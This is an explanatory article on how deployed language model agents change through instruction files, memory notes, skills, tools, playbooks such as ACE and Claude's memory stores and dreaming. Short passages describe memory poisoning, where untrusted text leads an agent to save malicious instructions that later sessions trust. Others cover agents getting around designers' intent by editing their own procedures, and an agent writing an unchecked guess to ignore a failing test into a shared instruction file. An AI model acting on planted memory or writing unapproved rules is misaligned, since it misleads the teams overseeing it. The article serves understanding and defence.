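# How deployed AI agents adapt through memory, skills and tools

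## How an agent can change after release while its model stays fixed

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses what to do next, such as which file to open, which command to run or what to answer. Developers train the model before releasing it, and in most agents it doesn't change afterwards because further training takes a lot of data and computing. The agent can still change, because people or the agent itself can alter the text, files and programs around the model. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of such systems, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the largest gains in reliability came from such changes, without a new model.

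### The model and the program around it

A large language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Picking one token after another produces a reply. The probabilities depend only on the input text and the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes language models as stateless, meaning that they keep no information from one call to the next. If a program sends a model the same text on two different days, the model computes the same probabilities both times, whatever happened in between.

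A chat feels continuous only because the program sends the whole conversation again with each new message. That text must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's current Claude models accept up to a million tokens. When one session (a single run or conversation) ends and another begins, the window starts empty, and nothing from the old session enters it unless a program puts it there. Zhou and colleagues call this "partial amnesia", partial because the model's weights still hold what it learned in training. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one large codebase over many sessions. Every Monday it works out the directory layout again, then retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

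Engineers call the program around the model the harness. According to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), the harness controls what information reaches the model at each step, which tools the model can use, which parts of a long conversation are kept and when the task counts as finished. A tool is a function that the model can call through the harness, such as a web search or a shell command. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. Before the user types anything, Claude Code fills part of the context window with the project's instruction file, notes from earlier sessions, the names of available tools and short descriptions of skills. Skills are reusable packages of instructions that the agent loads when a task calls for them. Text that the harness adds without a request from the model is called injected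 context.

### The formal picture

Let θ stand for the weights and c for everything in the context window. The agent's next action a is then a random draw from a distribution that θ and c fix between them:

a ~ π_θ(a | c)

c = assemble(instructions, retrieved memory, loaded skills, tool descriptions, history so far)

The second line follows the breakdown in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), with skills added. The agent's harness rebuilds c repeatedly during a task, adding new tool results and dropping older material.

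If the model's weights θ never change, only the context c can make it choose differently. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that writes its own skills, starts from the premise that all adaptation must therefore come from the input. This is nearly a tautology, but it gives a useful test. When someone reports that a deployed agent has learned something, one can ask which text changed and where it is kept. The formula covers only the choice of an action, not its effect. If an engineer rewrites the program behind a tool, the same call with the same context can have a different result.

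For a change to outlast the session, something outside the model has to store it. Call that store M. After a task, the agent or its harness updates it:

M′ = Write(M, trajectory, feedback), with θ constant

The trajectory is the record of what the agent saw and did. Feedback can be a test result, an error message or a correction from the user. *Memento-Skills* also has a formula for how the store then affects behaviour. With s for the present situation and m for one stored item, it reads:

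π(a | s, M) = Σ_m μ(m | s, M) · p_θ(a | s, m)

Here μ is the probability that the harness retrieves item m, and p_θ is the probability that the fixed model takes action a given that item. For example, suppose a model starts the database before running tests 90% of the time when it has the right note, and 10% of the time when it has an irrelevant one. If the harness finds the right note in 80% of cases, the agent starts the database with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If better search finds the note in 95% of cases, this rises to 0.86. Deleting the note lowers it to 0.10. p_θ is the same in all three cases.

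### Writing, managing and reading

Du describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Writing means selecting which parts of the trajectory to keep. Du considers storing everything word for word almost always wrong, because greetings and repeated confirmations clutter every later search. A careful write step removes this noise, standardizes dates and names, merges duplicates and attaches the time, the source and a level of confidence.

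Managing is the upkeep of the store afterwards: summarising, settling contradictions, deleting. Some systems do this in a separate run between tasks.

Reading brings stored records back into c, but finding the right ones is hard. A user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but a similarity search returns whichever sentence most resembles the question. Practical systems may first check whether the step needs a search, then narrow the candidates with a fast filter before a slower program ranks them. A token limit keeps old records from crowding out the task. A well-chosen record helps only if the model acts on it, so *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) treats producing good updates and benefiting from them as separate capabilities.

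An agent's mistake can persist because its later notes are based on its own actions. Du gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a web service always returns an error with a certain parameter. The agent then avoids that call, so it never sees the evidence that would correct the note. One remedy is to make the agent cite the specific failures behind each conclusion so that a person can check them, though even genuine failures may be unrepresentative.

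An agent also needs a way to decide when each step happens. Fixed rules, such as "summarise every 20 turns", are predictable and easy to debug, but they apply regardless of what the turns contain. Many harnesses instead give the model the memory operations as tools, so the quality of the memory depends on how well the model follows the instructions for using them. Developers can also train a model to manage its memory, which moves part of the solution back into the weights.

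### Four kinds of memory

The usual terms for what an agent stores come from psychology. Sumers and colleagues borrowed them from cognitive architectures, rule-based programs such as Soar that researchers have built since the 1980s to reproduce human problem solving. Their framework for language agents, CoALA, distinguishes working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory.

Working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision, including the latest input, its goals and intermediate results. Many writers equate it with the context window. CoALA defines it a little more broadly, as a data structure from which the harness builds the text for each call to the model.

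Episodic memory records particular events, and semantic memory records general facts. Du shows how episodic memories can become semantic ones. If a user corrects the format of a date on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, each correction is an episode. A record that the user prefers day, month, year is semantic, and few systems infer that preference from the corrections without a prompt or a hand-written rule.

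Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do things. CoALA places part of it in the model's weights, where nobody can read it, and part in the agent's code. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) describes it as the type of memory treated least explicitly, because it is scattered across prompt templates, skill libraries and workflow scripts. CoALA warns that letting an agent write to its own procedural memory is significantly riskier than letting it store facts or events, because the agent can easily introduce bugs or get around what its designers intended.

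CoALA's scheme sorts memories well but gives little guidance on maintaining them, an objection raised in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026). An agent should keep a research finding until better evidence replaces it, but the memory that a user corrected it yesterday should fade unless the correction is part of a pattern. CoALA puts both in long-term memory without separate rules for updating or decay, so the harness designer has to supply those rules.

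### What persistent memory is not

Several other processes also make an agent behave differently, and it is easy to mistake them for memory in the sense of M.

Learning within one conversation is the most familiar kind of change. If the prompt includes a few worked examples, or the user tells the agent that it has misread a file, its next answers improve. This changes the context c but not the model M, so the improvement ends with the session. When a user reopens a saved session, the harness reloads the old transcript and the same conversation continues, but a new session starts without it.

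Compaction keeps a long session going by having the harness replace the conversation so far with a summary when the context window is nearly full. Claude Code then reloads the project's main instruction file and the agent's saved notes from disk, and rereads up to five recently modified files. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation has no copy on disk, and the summary may omit it. Du gives the example of an agent with 50 interactions a day. After a week, its 350 turns have been through at least three rounds of summary, and a rule from the first day, never to call the production database directly, may have survived the first round but been lost by the third. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, points out that a summary can also keep a mistaken conclusion after the material behind it has gone.

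A larger context window postpones compaction but does not replace a memory store. Du cites MemoryArena, a 2026 benchmark in which later tasks depend on what the agent learned in earlier sessions. Agents with active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, while those with only a long context completed roughly 45%.

Fine-tuning is further training, so it changes θ. CoALA also counts it as learning, as a way of writing to the procedural memory in the weights. Du gives three reasons why most deployed agents keep their memory outside the model. Nobody can locate a particular fact, such as a user's birthday, in the weights, methods for removing it are immature, and each new fact requires another round of training. These reasons don't settle whether stored text can teach a model a new ability as well as training can, which has to be tested by experiment.

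### What changes, and who changes it

Two questions make very different agents comparable: what changes, and who makes the change.

Researchers differ in how they classify the parts of an agent that can change. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) gives its agent four editable parts around a frozen model: the standing prompt, code that runs at set points in the workflow, a file of lessons and the tools. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses the broader categories of model, context, tools and architecture. When the weights are fixed, it is enough to distinguish injected text, notes, skills, tools and harness code.

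Who makes the change varies along a scale, and at one end a person writes it. For example, users can write instructions for Claude Code in a file called CLAUDE.md, and Anthropic advises them to include whatever they would otherwise have to explain again.

An agent can also propose changes for a person to approve. Claude Code can check a project's instruction files for outdated or conflicting rules and suggest edits, but it makes no edits until the user tells it to. A change that a person writes or approves before it takes effect is a human-directed extension of the agent.

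Some agents also put changes into effect on their own. Claude Code saves notes about the user's corrections and preferences, and does so by default in local sessions. The user can read and delete these notes later, but nobody approves them beforehand. In *Self-Harness* (2026), the agent's model examines groups of its own failures and proposes limited edits to the harness. The system keeps the edits that pass its tests, as judged by an automatic evaluator that the agent cannot change.

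The most far-reaching change an agent can make is to the process that produces its later changes. Most research systems don't allow this. Usually one program reads another program's records and edits that program's harness, while the editing program runs on a fixed harness that people designed. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* describes a system without a separate editing program. This approach is recent; in 2023 Sumers and colleagues knew of no language agent that rewrote its own procedures for learning or deciding. Lasting changes that an agent makes without a person's approval are called autonomous self-modification, although people disagree about whether a saved note alone counts.

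The distinction affects how much to trust what is in the store. A convention approved by a project's maintainers and a guess the agent made halfway through a task can look identical as text. AAIF warns that when a store mixes them, the guess can gain the same authority as the convention.

### One lesson in five forms

Suppose a coding agent runs a project's tests and they fail because they can't connect to the database. The agent finds that the database is not running, starts it, and the tests pass. This can happen in Anthropic's cloud sessions. *Configure cloud environments* explains that their virtual machines come with the PostgreSQL database installed but not running, and that the command `service postgresql start` starts it. The platform can save a copy of the disk for later sessions, but running programs do not carry over. The database is therefore off again in the next session, and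 the agent has to work out the fix again unless the lesson was saved.

The simplest place to store a new instruction is the project's instruction file, for example as the line "Run `service postgresql start` before the tests." Every session then includes that line, even when the agent is only correcting spelling in the documentation.

The agent could save a note instead. In an almost identical example in Anthropic's documentation, a user asks Claude to remember that some tests need a local Redis server, another kind of database. Without such a request, Claude Code might not save the lesson, because it skips debugging fixes and anything else it can work out from the code. Its notes also stay on one machine, so a note saved on a developer's laptop isn't available in a cloud session.

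The lesson can be stored as a skill, a folder containing a text file that explains how to test this project and a script that starts the database, waits until it accepts connections and runs the tests. This lets the agent follow a long procedure using little context, provided that the model identifies the skill as relevant from a short description.

A developer could also add a tool called `run_tests` whose code starts the database first. The model then does not need the lesson, but it can still run the tests through the ordinary shell and get the same failure as before.

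The remaining option is to change the harness. Claude Code supports hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed events. A hook that runs at the start of a session can launch the database before the model acts.

| Form of the lesson | When it loads | Read or executed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in an instruction file | In full, at the start of every session | Read | Delete the line or restore the file's earlier version |
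| Saved note | An index at the start, the details when the agent opens them | Read | Edit or delete the note |
| Skill with a script | Name and description at the start, the rest on use | Text read, script executed if the model runs it | Remove the folder or switch the skill off |
| Tool | Name at the start, full definition when needed | Executed when the model calls it | Disconnect the tool or restore its earlier code |
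| Hook in the harness | Outside the context; runs at the start of every session | Executed every time | Remove the entry from the settings |

Moving the lesson from text into code makes it more dependable. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) recommends hooks for anything that has to happen every time, because a model usually follows written instructions but can lapse in a long session or an ambiguous situation. Code is also more rigid, however. If the project later moves to a different database, a model that reads the old instruction next to the new configuration might notice the mismatch, while a hook would keep starting a server that nobody uses.

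The form of a change also doesn't determine who makes it. A person can write the note, and an agent with permission to edit the settings file can install the hook. Undoing the change can also be harder than it looks in the table. Deleting the line keeps it out of future sessions, but any code the agent wrote because of it remains in the project. AAIF adds that information remains in whatever a system has derived from it. If the agent copied the instruction into a note or a skill before someone deleted the original, it will still start the database in the next session.

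## Text loaded into every session, from hand-written instruction files to self-edited playbooks

The simplest place to put the database lesson was a line in the project's instruction file. Many software projects now keep such a file, and in 2026 several researchers tested whether it helps. An agent can also write its own text that is loaded into every session, and edit it after each task without waiting for a person.

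### Where the files sit and which one wins

Claude Code looks for a file called CLAUDE.md. Other coding agents look for AGENTS.md, a format that began with OpenAI's agent Codex. More than 60,000 code repositories had adopted it by January 2026, according to *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Both are plain text files that people fill with build commands, coding conventions and warnings. Anthropic recommends instructions concrete enough to check, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly", and suggests adding a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time.

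An agent can load several of these files at once. An organisation can install one for everyone who uses a machine, a developer can keep a personal one for all projects, and a team can share one in the project's repository. A fourth, CLAUDE.local.md, holds one person's private instructions for one project. At launch, Claude Code loads the files in the folder where the user started it and in every folder above it. A file in a subfolder loads only when the agent opens something there. Developers can also write rules for particular file types, which load when the agent works with a matching file.

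When instruction files conflict, none is guaranteed to take priority. Claude Code joins the files end to end, from the broadest scope to the narrowest, so a project's instructions come after the user's personal ones. Anthropic warns that if the personal file specifies tabs and the project file specifies spaces, Claude may follow either. An older version of Anthropic's documentation stated that files higher in the hierarchy take precedence, so some developers may still rely on a ranking that is no longer documented.

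By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if there is no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or any folder above it. If a developer adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, Claude Code therefore stops reading the team's instructions in that developer's sessions, perhaps without the developer noticing.

### Keeping approved rules apart from guesses

A project's instruction file is usually under version control, so the team can review changes to it just as they review changes to the code. Claude Code stores the notes the agent writes for itself in a separate folder. This makes it less likely that a guess will be mistaken for an approved convention, the danger described in the previous section. AAIF extends that warning to web pages the agent has read and to notes based on them.

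Suppose an agent sees a test fail, reruns it, sees it pass and concludes that failures of this test don't matter. A later session could check that conclusion if the agent recorded it as an observation in a dated note. But if the agent added it to CLAUDE.md, every teammate's agent would read it as an instruction to ignore the test, and nobody could see from the line that it was based on a single rerun.

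However, a person may not have written or checked the file's contents. Claude Code's `/init` command has the agent study the code and draft a CLAUDE.md, and a user can ask the agent to add a line at any time. The separation depends on somebody reading the draft before the team adopts it.

### What always-loaded text costs

The most visible drawback of an instruction file is the tokens it uses, because the harness sends it again with every call to the model. Developers' files averaged 641 words, or very roughly 850 tokens, in the repositories studied in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). A file of that length adds almost 40,000 input tokens over a 45-step task. Providers charge less for text that they can reuse from a cache, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count.

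A second drawback is that agents attend less to each instruction. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because agents follow longer files less reliably. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) cites work showing that models often underuse material in the middle of a long prompt, and *Context Engineering* (2026) cites a test of 18 models whose effective context windows were significantly smaller than advertised. It is less clear how much this matters for an ordinary instruction file. Gloaguen and colleagues tested files of 24 to 2,003 words and found no relation between a file's length and the agent's success.

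Rules also go out of date when a team renames a command, drops a library or moves to a newer model but leaves the old line in the file. AAIF describes how a file gradually collects past decisions, debugging notes and duplicated facts, so that people can still read all of it but can't tell which parts to trust.

### Do instruction files help?

Lulla and colleagues measured how a project's AGENTS.md file affects Codex's speed. They took 124 code changes, each of at most 100 lines, that maintainers of 10 repositories had already accepted. For each one, they reset the repository to its state just before the change and had Codex make the change twice, once with the file and once without it. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. They didn't test whether the code was correct, and only checked 50 of the tasks to make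 sure that the agent had made a real attempt.

Gloaguen and colleagues measured correctness, and the result was much less encouraging. They built 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files, and used hidden tests to check whether the agent had succeeded. Four agents attempted every task in three conditions: with no file, with a file generated by the agent's own model, and with the developers' file. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost of model calls per task.

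| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2%, $1.15 | 65.2%, $1.33 | 70.3%, $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2%, $0.38 | 68.1%, $0.57 | 68.1%, $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3%, $0.18 | 50.7%, $0.20 | 55.8%, $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B | 45.7%, $0.13 | 47.1%, $0.15 | 53.6%, $0.15 |

Each success rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so most of the differences within a row could be chance. Across the four agents, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 points on average (p = 0.21, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five). Generated files lowered it by about 2 points, which could also be chance. The difference between the developers' files and the generated ones was statistically significant, in favor of the developers' files. The rise in cost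 was also significant, averaging 23% for generated files. On a further 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark drawn from popular repositories, generated files raised the cost by 20% and lowered success by half a point.

The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the repository, which accounts for much of the extra cost. In a follow-up with GPT-5.2, deleting the testing instructions from generated files cut the cost per task from $0.47 to $0.37 with no significant loss of accuracy.

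Overviews of the repository were the least useful part. Eight of the twelve developer-written files had one, but agents with an overview took about as many steps to reach a relevant file as agents without one. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the overviews mostly repeated what the agent could read elsewhere, so they deleted all other documentation from the repositories and reran three of the agents. The generated files then improved success by 2.7% on average and outperformed the developer-written ones. This supports their advice to write down only what the repository doesn't already show. Anthropic now applies similar advice in Claude Code's `/doctor` command, which proposes cutting directory layouts, dependency lists and architecture overviews from a project's CLAUDE.md while keeping pitfalls, the reasons for decisions and unusual conventions.

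Khatri ran a smaller test with newer models, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and added a condition in which the agent could look up pages of a project wiki as needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts with no file, 55.6% with the full file always loaded and 55.6% with the wiki. Codex succeeded in 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%, respectively. With only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the test had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-point effect, so its results are weak evidence on their own.

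In the near misses that Khatri examined, the agents lacked skill rather than knowledge. In one, an agent wrote an entire compiler optimisation, but it contained a bug. In another, the task called for refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Adding build commands to an instruction file would not have fixed either mistake.

One line in the instruction file of opshin, a specialised compiler, did change how an agent worked. It warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the warning and 2.44 times with the file loaded. Average working time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This comes from five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards, but the mechanism is plausible because the agent could otherwise learn how long the suite takes only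 by running it.

It's still unclear why Lulla and colleagues saw Codex work faster with a file while Gloaguen and colleagues saw its costs rise, though both used versions of the same model. Lulla and colleagues used smaller changes and selected files that covered conventions, architecture and a project description. The average effect of "a file" may be the wrong thing to measure. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) objects that earlier token comparisons treated AGENTS.md as a single unit, and studies its categories of instruction separately. Hidden tests also miss part of what teams want from these files, since code can pass every test and still break the project's naming rules.

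### When the agent edits the text

A person has to notice a mistake before writing a rule against it, but several research systems use a model to do this instead. In Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, an agent that has failed at a task describes in words what went wrong and uses that reflection to plan better. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) argues that Reflexion and similar methods build context for single interactions, so knowledge doesn't accumulate over the long term.

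Dynamic Cheatsheet, by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025), keeps one document across many problems. After each problem, the model updates this cheatsheet with strategies and code snippets that might help later. The model doesn't need the correct answers, since it learns from its own attempts. In the cumulative version, it rewrites the whole cheatsheet every time.

That last step can go badly wrong, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for email, files, music and payments. After 60 steps the cheatsheet had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent scored 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the cheatsheet as 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same agent scored with no cheatsheet. Zhang and colleagues call this context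 collapse. This is a single case, but each rewrite puts the entire document at risk, and nothing in the method prevents another collapse.

They also describe a slower version of the problem, called brevity bias, in which methods that repeatedly improve a prompt tend to converge on short, general advice. In earlier work on generating software tests, the prompts repeatedly became near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", which is too general to help with any particular project.

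### How ACE edits a playbook

Zhang and colleagues' method, Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), stores lessons as a list of entries called a playbook. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of advice, and counts of how often that advice helped and how often it did harm. The advice in an entry for AppWorld might be that a music app returns its song list in pages, so the agent has to request every page.

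Three roles share the work. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which entries were useful or misleading. The reflector reads the record of the attempt and any feedback, such as an error message, then draws lessons and refines them in up to five rounds. The curator turns those lessons into a few new entries. Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook without a model. The code also compares entries by meaning and removes near-duplicates, either after each update or when the playbook outgrows the context window.

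In the experiments, the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, filled all three roles, so the generator's improvement can't have come from a stronger model.

*DeepEdu-F* (2026), which builds a system for Vietnamese education on top of ACE, writes ACE's form of the Write step from the previous section in one line, with P for the playbook and Δ for the edits after task t:

P_(t+1) = Apply(P_t, Δ_t)

Apply protects the playbook against collapse. In a full rewrite, the model has to reproduce every old entry, and any it leaves out are lost. Even if an entry had a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, its chance of surviving 60 would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. ACE's curator writes only Δ. Old entries stay in the playbook word for word unless the code removes them as duplicates or prunes them to save space, so a bad response from the model can add a poor entry but can't erase the others.

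Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with and without itemised edits, the method it uses to save lessons. On AppWorld's standard test set, the plain agent completed 63.7% of tasks, ACE without itemised edits completed 67.3%, and ACE with them completed 76.2%. Itemised edits therefore accounted for most of the gain, 8.9 of 12.5 percentage points.

ACE can run offline or online. Offline, it builds the playbook from training tasks before the agent is deployed, which would let a person review the entries first. Online, it edits the playbook after each real task and uses the new version for the next. In the previous section's terms, online editing is autonomous self-modification, although it changes only the playbook's text, not the agent's program.

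### The gains, and the signal they depend on

ACE raised the average score across AppWorld's measures from 42.4% to 59.4% offline and 59.5% online, compared with 51.9% for Dynamic Cheatsheet. Offline ACE also raised scores from 67.5% to 85.5% on Formula, a benchmark of financial calculations, and from 75.2% to 90.2% on a medical diagnosis test. Other models gained too, but weaker ones gained less. Llama 3.3 70B improved by only 2.4 points on FiNER, which involves labelling figures in financial reports, probably because it writes poorer reflections.

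ACE's playbook increases the agent's input on AppWorld from about 172,000 to about 366,000 tokens per task. Zhang and colleagues report that caching cuts ACE's input cost by 82.6%, but that is relative to ACE without caching. An agent without ACE could use the same cache, so the playbook still costs extra.

The need for a reliable signal of success is a more serious problem. The reflector can draw a sound lesson only if it has evidence of whether the attempt worked. AppWorld supplies that evidence, because code either runs or produces an error, and offline ACE did almost as well there without the correct answers (57.2%) as with them (59.4%). FiNER asks the model to choose among 139 labels, and a wrong label triggers no error message. Online ACE scored 76.7% on FiNER when given the correct answer after each attempt. Without the answers it scored 67.3%, below the unadapted model's 70.7%, and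 Dynamic Cheatsheet also fell below that baseline.

A wrong lesson does lasting damage because the generator reads it on every later task. ACE can still perform well with occasional wrong lessons if most of the feedback is sound. Zhang and colleagues tested this by deliberately making the reflector give harmful advice. Accuracy on FiNER was 78.3% with no harmful reflections, 76.1% with one in every five steps, and 66.7% when every reflection was harmful.

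A playbook can also appear to help when the agent is only benefiting from extra attempts. To check for this, a reset run has the same agent repeat the same tasks, but its stored text is wiped before each one. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this comparison for ACE-RL, a variant that combines playbook editing with reinforcement learning, a form of further training. On a scale from 0 to 1, keeping the edits while holding the trained model fixed added 0.105 to the AppWorld score by the second visit to a task and 0.090 to the score on a software benchmark by the third. On the code-breaking game Mastermind, the benefit faded after the third visit, and from the fifth onwards the agent with no playbook scored slightly higher.

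### Longer playbooks and their successors

In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, another group (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) reran ACE with its published code. They confirmed that it works on FiNER, where offline ACE raised accuracy from 58% to 71% on their subset of the data. It also raised accuracy at predicting chemical reactions from 6% to 18%. On diagnosing diseases from patients' descriptions, however, online ACE scored 62.3%, slightly below the plain model's 63.7%. Filling the context with solved examples worked better on that task than even offline ACE.

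Ye and colleagues also found that the playbook grew from 12,000 tokens after one pass through the FiNER training data to 79,000 by the end of training, while the agent's score went from 71% to 70%. They were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, but Zhang and colleagues' own figures agree with theirs. Accuracy was 78.6% when the FiNER playbook was capped at 10,000 tokens and 78.3% when it was capped at 100,000. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' argument that models do best with long, inclusive playbooks. Itemised edits keep good entries from vanishing, but nothing prompts the curator to reorganise a list that it only adds to.

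Meta Context Engineering, a rival method, uses one agent to decide how to build the context and a second to carry out the plan, using files and code of its own design. The second agent can review a large batch of attempts and restructure the whole context. The system keeps a new version only if it scores better on separate validation tasks, so a collapse would not go unnoticed. On FiNER the method reached 73% with a context of about 1,500 tokens and 75% with 20,000. Training took 1.9 hours, compared with 25.8 for ACE.

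Other successors keep the itemised entries but stop loading all of them for every task. *RIZZ* (2026) notes that a rule that helps with one family of tasks may harm another, so it maintains many local playbooks and sends each task to a suitable one. It moves a rule into the shared playbook only after the rule has worked in several places. *DeepEdu-F* reports that ACE leaves open how to produce the edits and which entries to show as the playbook grows, and that both fail in practice. Its replacement, REPAIR, tries to address both problems.

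Xu and Wang (2026), in *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning*, take the question of what to show furthest. In their system, MEMCRYST, the result of a task never directly rewrites a stored fact. It changes how readily the system retrieves that fact next time. If the system has shown a fact in n tasks and the agent succeeded in h of them, the fact's score is:

C = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

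A new fact starts with a score of 0.5. After eight tasks with six successes, its score is 0.7. To rank facts, the system multiplies each fact's relevance to the current task by a weight based on its score. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the system succeeded 63.2% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the same model with no stored state. Xu and Wang caution that the score isn't the probability that a fact is true. A correct fact loses rank whenever the agent fails for an unrelated reason while that fact is in its context.

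## Notes the agent keeps for itself: Claude's memory files and "dreaming"

ACE loads its playbook on every task and updates it afterwards in a fixed routine. An agent can also manage its own notes, deciding during a task what to save and which old notes to open. Anthropic has been building this ability into Claude since 2025, and in November 2026 it published experiments on how well the ability works.

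### From MemGPT to a folder of files

The idea goes back at least to MemGPT, a system that Charles Packer and colleagues at UC Berkeley introduced in 2023. An operating system moves data between a computer's small working memory and its larger disk. agentic-ai's *Research Papers & Technical White Papers on Agent Memory* explains that MemGPT has the language model do the same with text, moving it between a limited "main context" and unlimited storage outside it. Text that leaves the context window is still available, but only if the model retrieves it.

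Anthropic's memory tool, released in September 2025, lets Claude keep notes in ordinary files. The developer sets up a folder called `/memories`, and Claude has six commands for working on it. `view` lists a folder or shows a file, `create` makes a new file, `str_replace` swaps one passage for another, and `insert` adds text at a given line. The other two are `delete` and `rename`. Claude requests these operations and the developer's program carries them out, so the developer decides where the files are and can refuse a request. In *Memory tool*, Anthropic tells developers to check every file path, because a malicious one could otherwise reach files outside the folder.

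Suppose a user asks for help with a customer service ticket. Claude views the folder and finds two files, one with customer service guidelines and one with refund policies. It opens the guidelines, reads that customers should be addressed by their first names, and drafts the reply that way. If it doesn't open the refund file, only the file's name takes up space in its context, which is a few tokens. Claude looks in the folder first because the platform adds an instruction to do so whenever the tool is on. The instruction also includes recording progress during the work, since Claude's context might be reset at any moment.

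Some of the commands guard against careless edits, but they don't check whether a note is accurate. `create` fails if the file already exists, and `str_replace` fails if the passage appears more than once, so Claude can't change the wrong copy by accident.

At the launch, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported an internal test on search tasks. Context editing, which clears old tool results from the context window, improved performance by 29% over the baseline, and combining it with the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. The memory tool therefore improved performance by about 8% over context editing alone (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). This is weak evidence because Anthropic published neither the underlying scores nor the number of tasks.

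### Stores that several agents share

In 2026 Anthropic added memory stores to Claude Managed Agents, a service in which it runs both the harness and the model. A store is a collection of text files that the agent sees as a folder and edits with its usual file tools. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a store holds up to 2,000 files of up to 100 kB each, and a session can use up to eight stores. Once a store is full, the agent can still edit existing files but can't add new ones.

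A developer can make each store read-only or writable. A company might put its standards in a read-only store that all its agents share, then give each customer a separate writable one. The file system enforces the setting, so an agent can't alter the company's standards even if a web page tricks it into trying. But stores are writable by default, and Anthropic warns that an agent reading untrusted text could save malicious instructions in a writable store, where agents in later sessions would trust them as memory.

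The platform saves a new version of a file every time it changes and records which session made the change. There is no restore command, so a developer undoes a bad edit by fetching the earlier text and writing it back. The platform always keeps the most recent versions but may delete others after 30 days. A developer who discovers a bad edit months later may therefore need a copy exported before it was made.

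Sharing a writable store creates a problem programmers call a lost update. Suppose two agents read a list with ten entries. The first adds an eleventh entry and saves the file. The second is still working from the ten-entry copy, so when it adds a different entry and saves the whole list, it erases the first agent's addition.

Developers can prevent this by attaching a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's text, to an update made through the programming interface. If another agent has changed the file since the writer read it, the fingerprints don't match and the platform rejects the update. The check only detects the conflict, so the writer then has to read the new version, combine the two sets of changes sensibly, and try again. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says several agents can use a store at once without overwriting each other, but the hash check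 is optional.

### How dreaming works

An agent that takes notes during a task has to guess what will matter later. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) introduces this problem with Kierkegaard's remark that people live life forward but understand it only backward. Anthropic addresses it with dreaming, which consolidates memory offline. Dreaming resembles sleep-time compute, which researchers at Berkeley and the company Letta proposed so that models could reorganise their context between interactions.

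Anthropic announced dreaming for Managed Agents at a developer conference on 6 May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026) and released it as a research preview. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns and curates the notes.

A dreaming run starts from an existing memory store and the transcripts of past sessions. According to a teaching guide by A2X, based on an Anthropic workshop, a second set of agents does the work, with one sub-agent for each session. These agents remove duplicates, fill in missing information, build an index and check notes against the transcripts. For example, if a note places a building east of a mountain, but in the transcript the player reaches the building before crossing the mountain from the west, the agent can correct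 the note.

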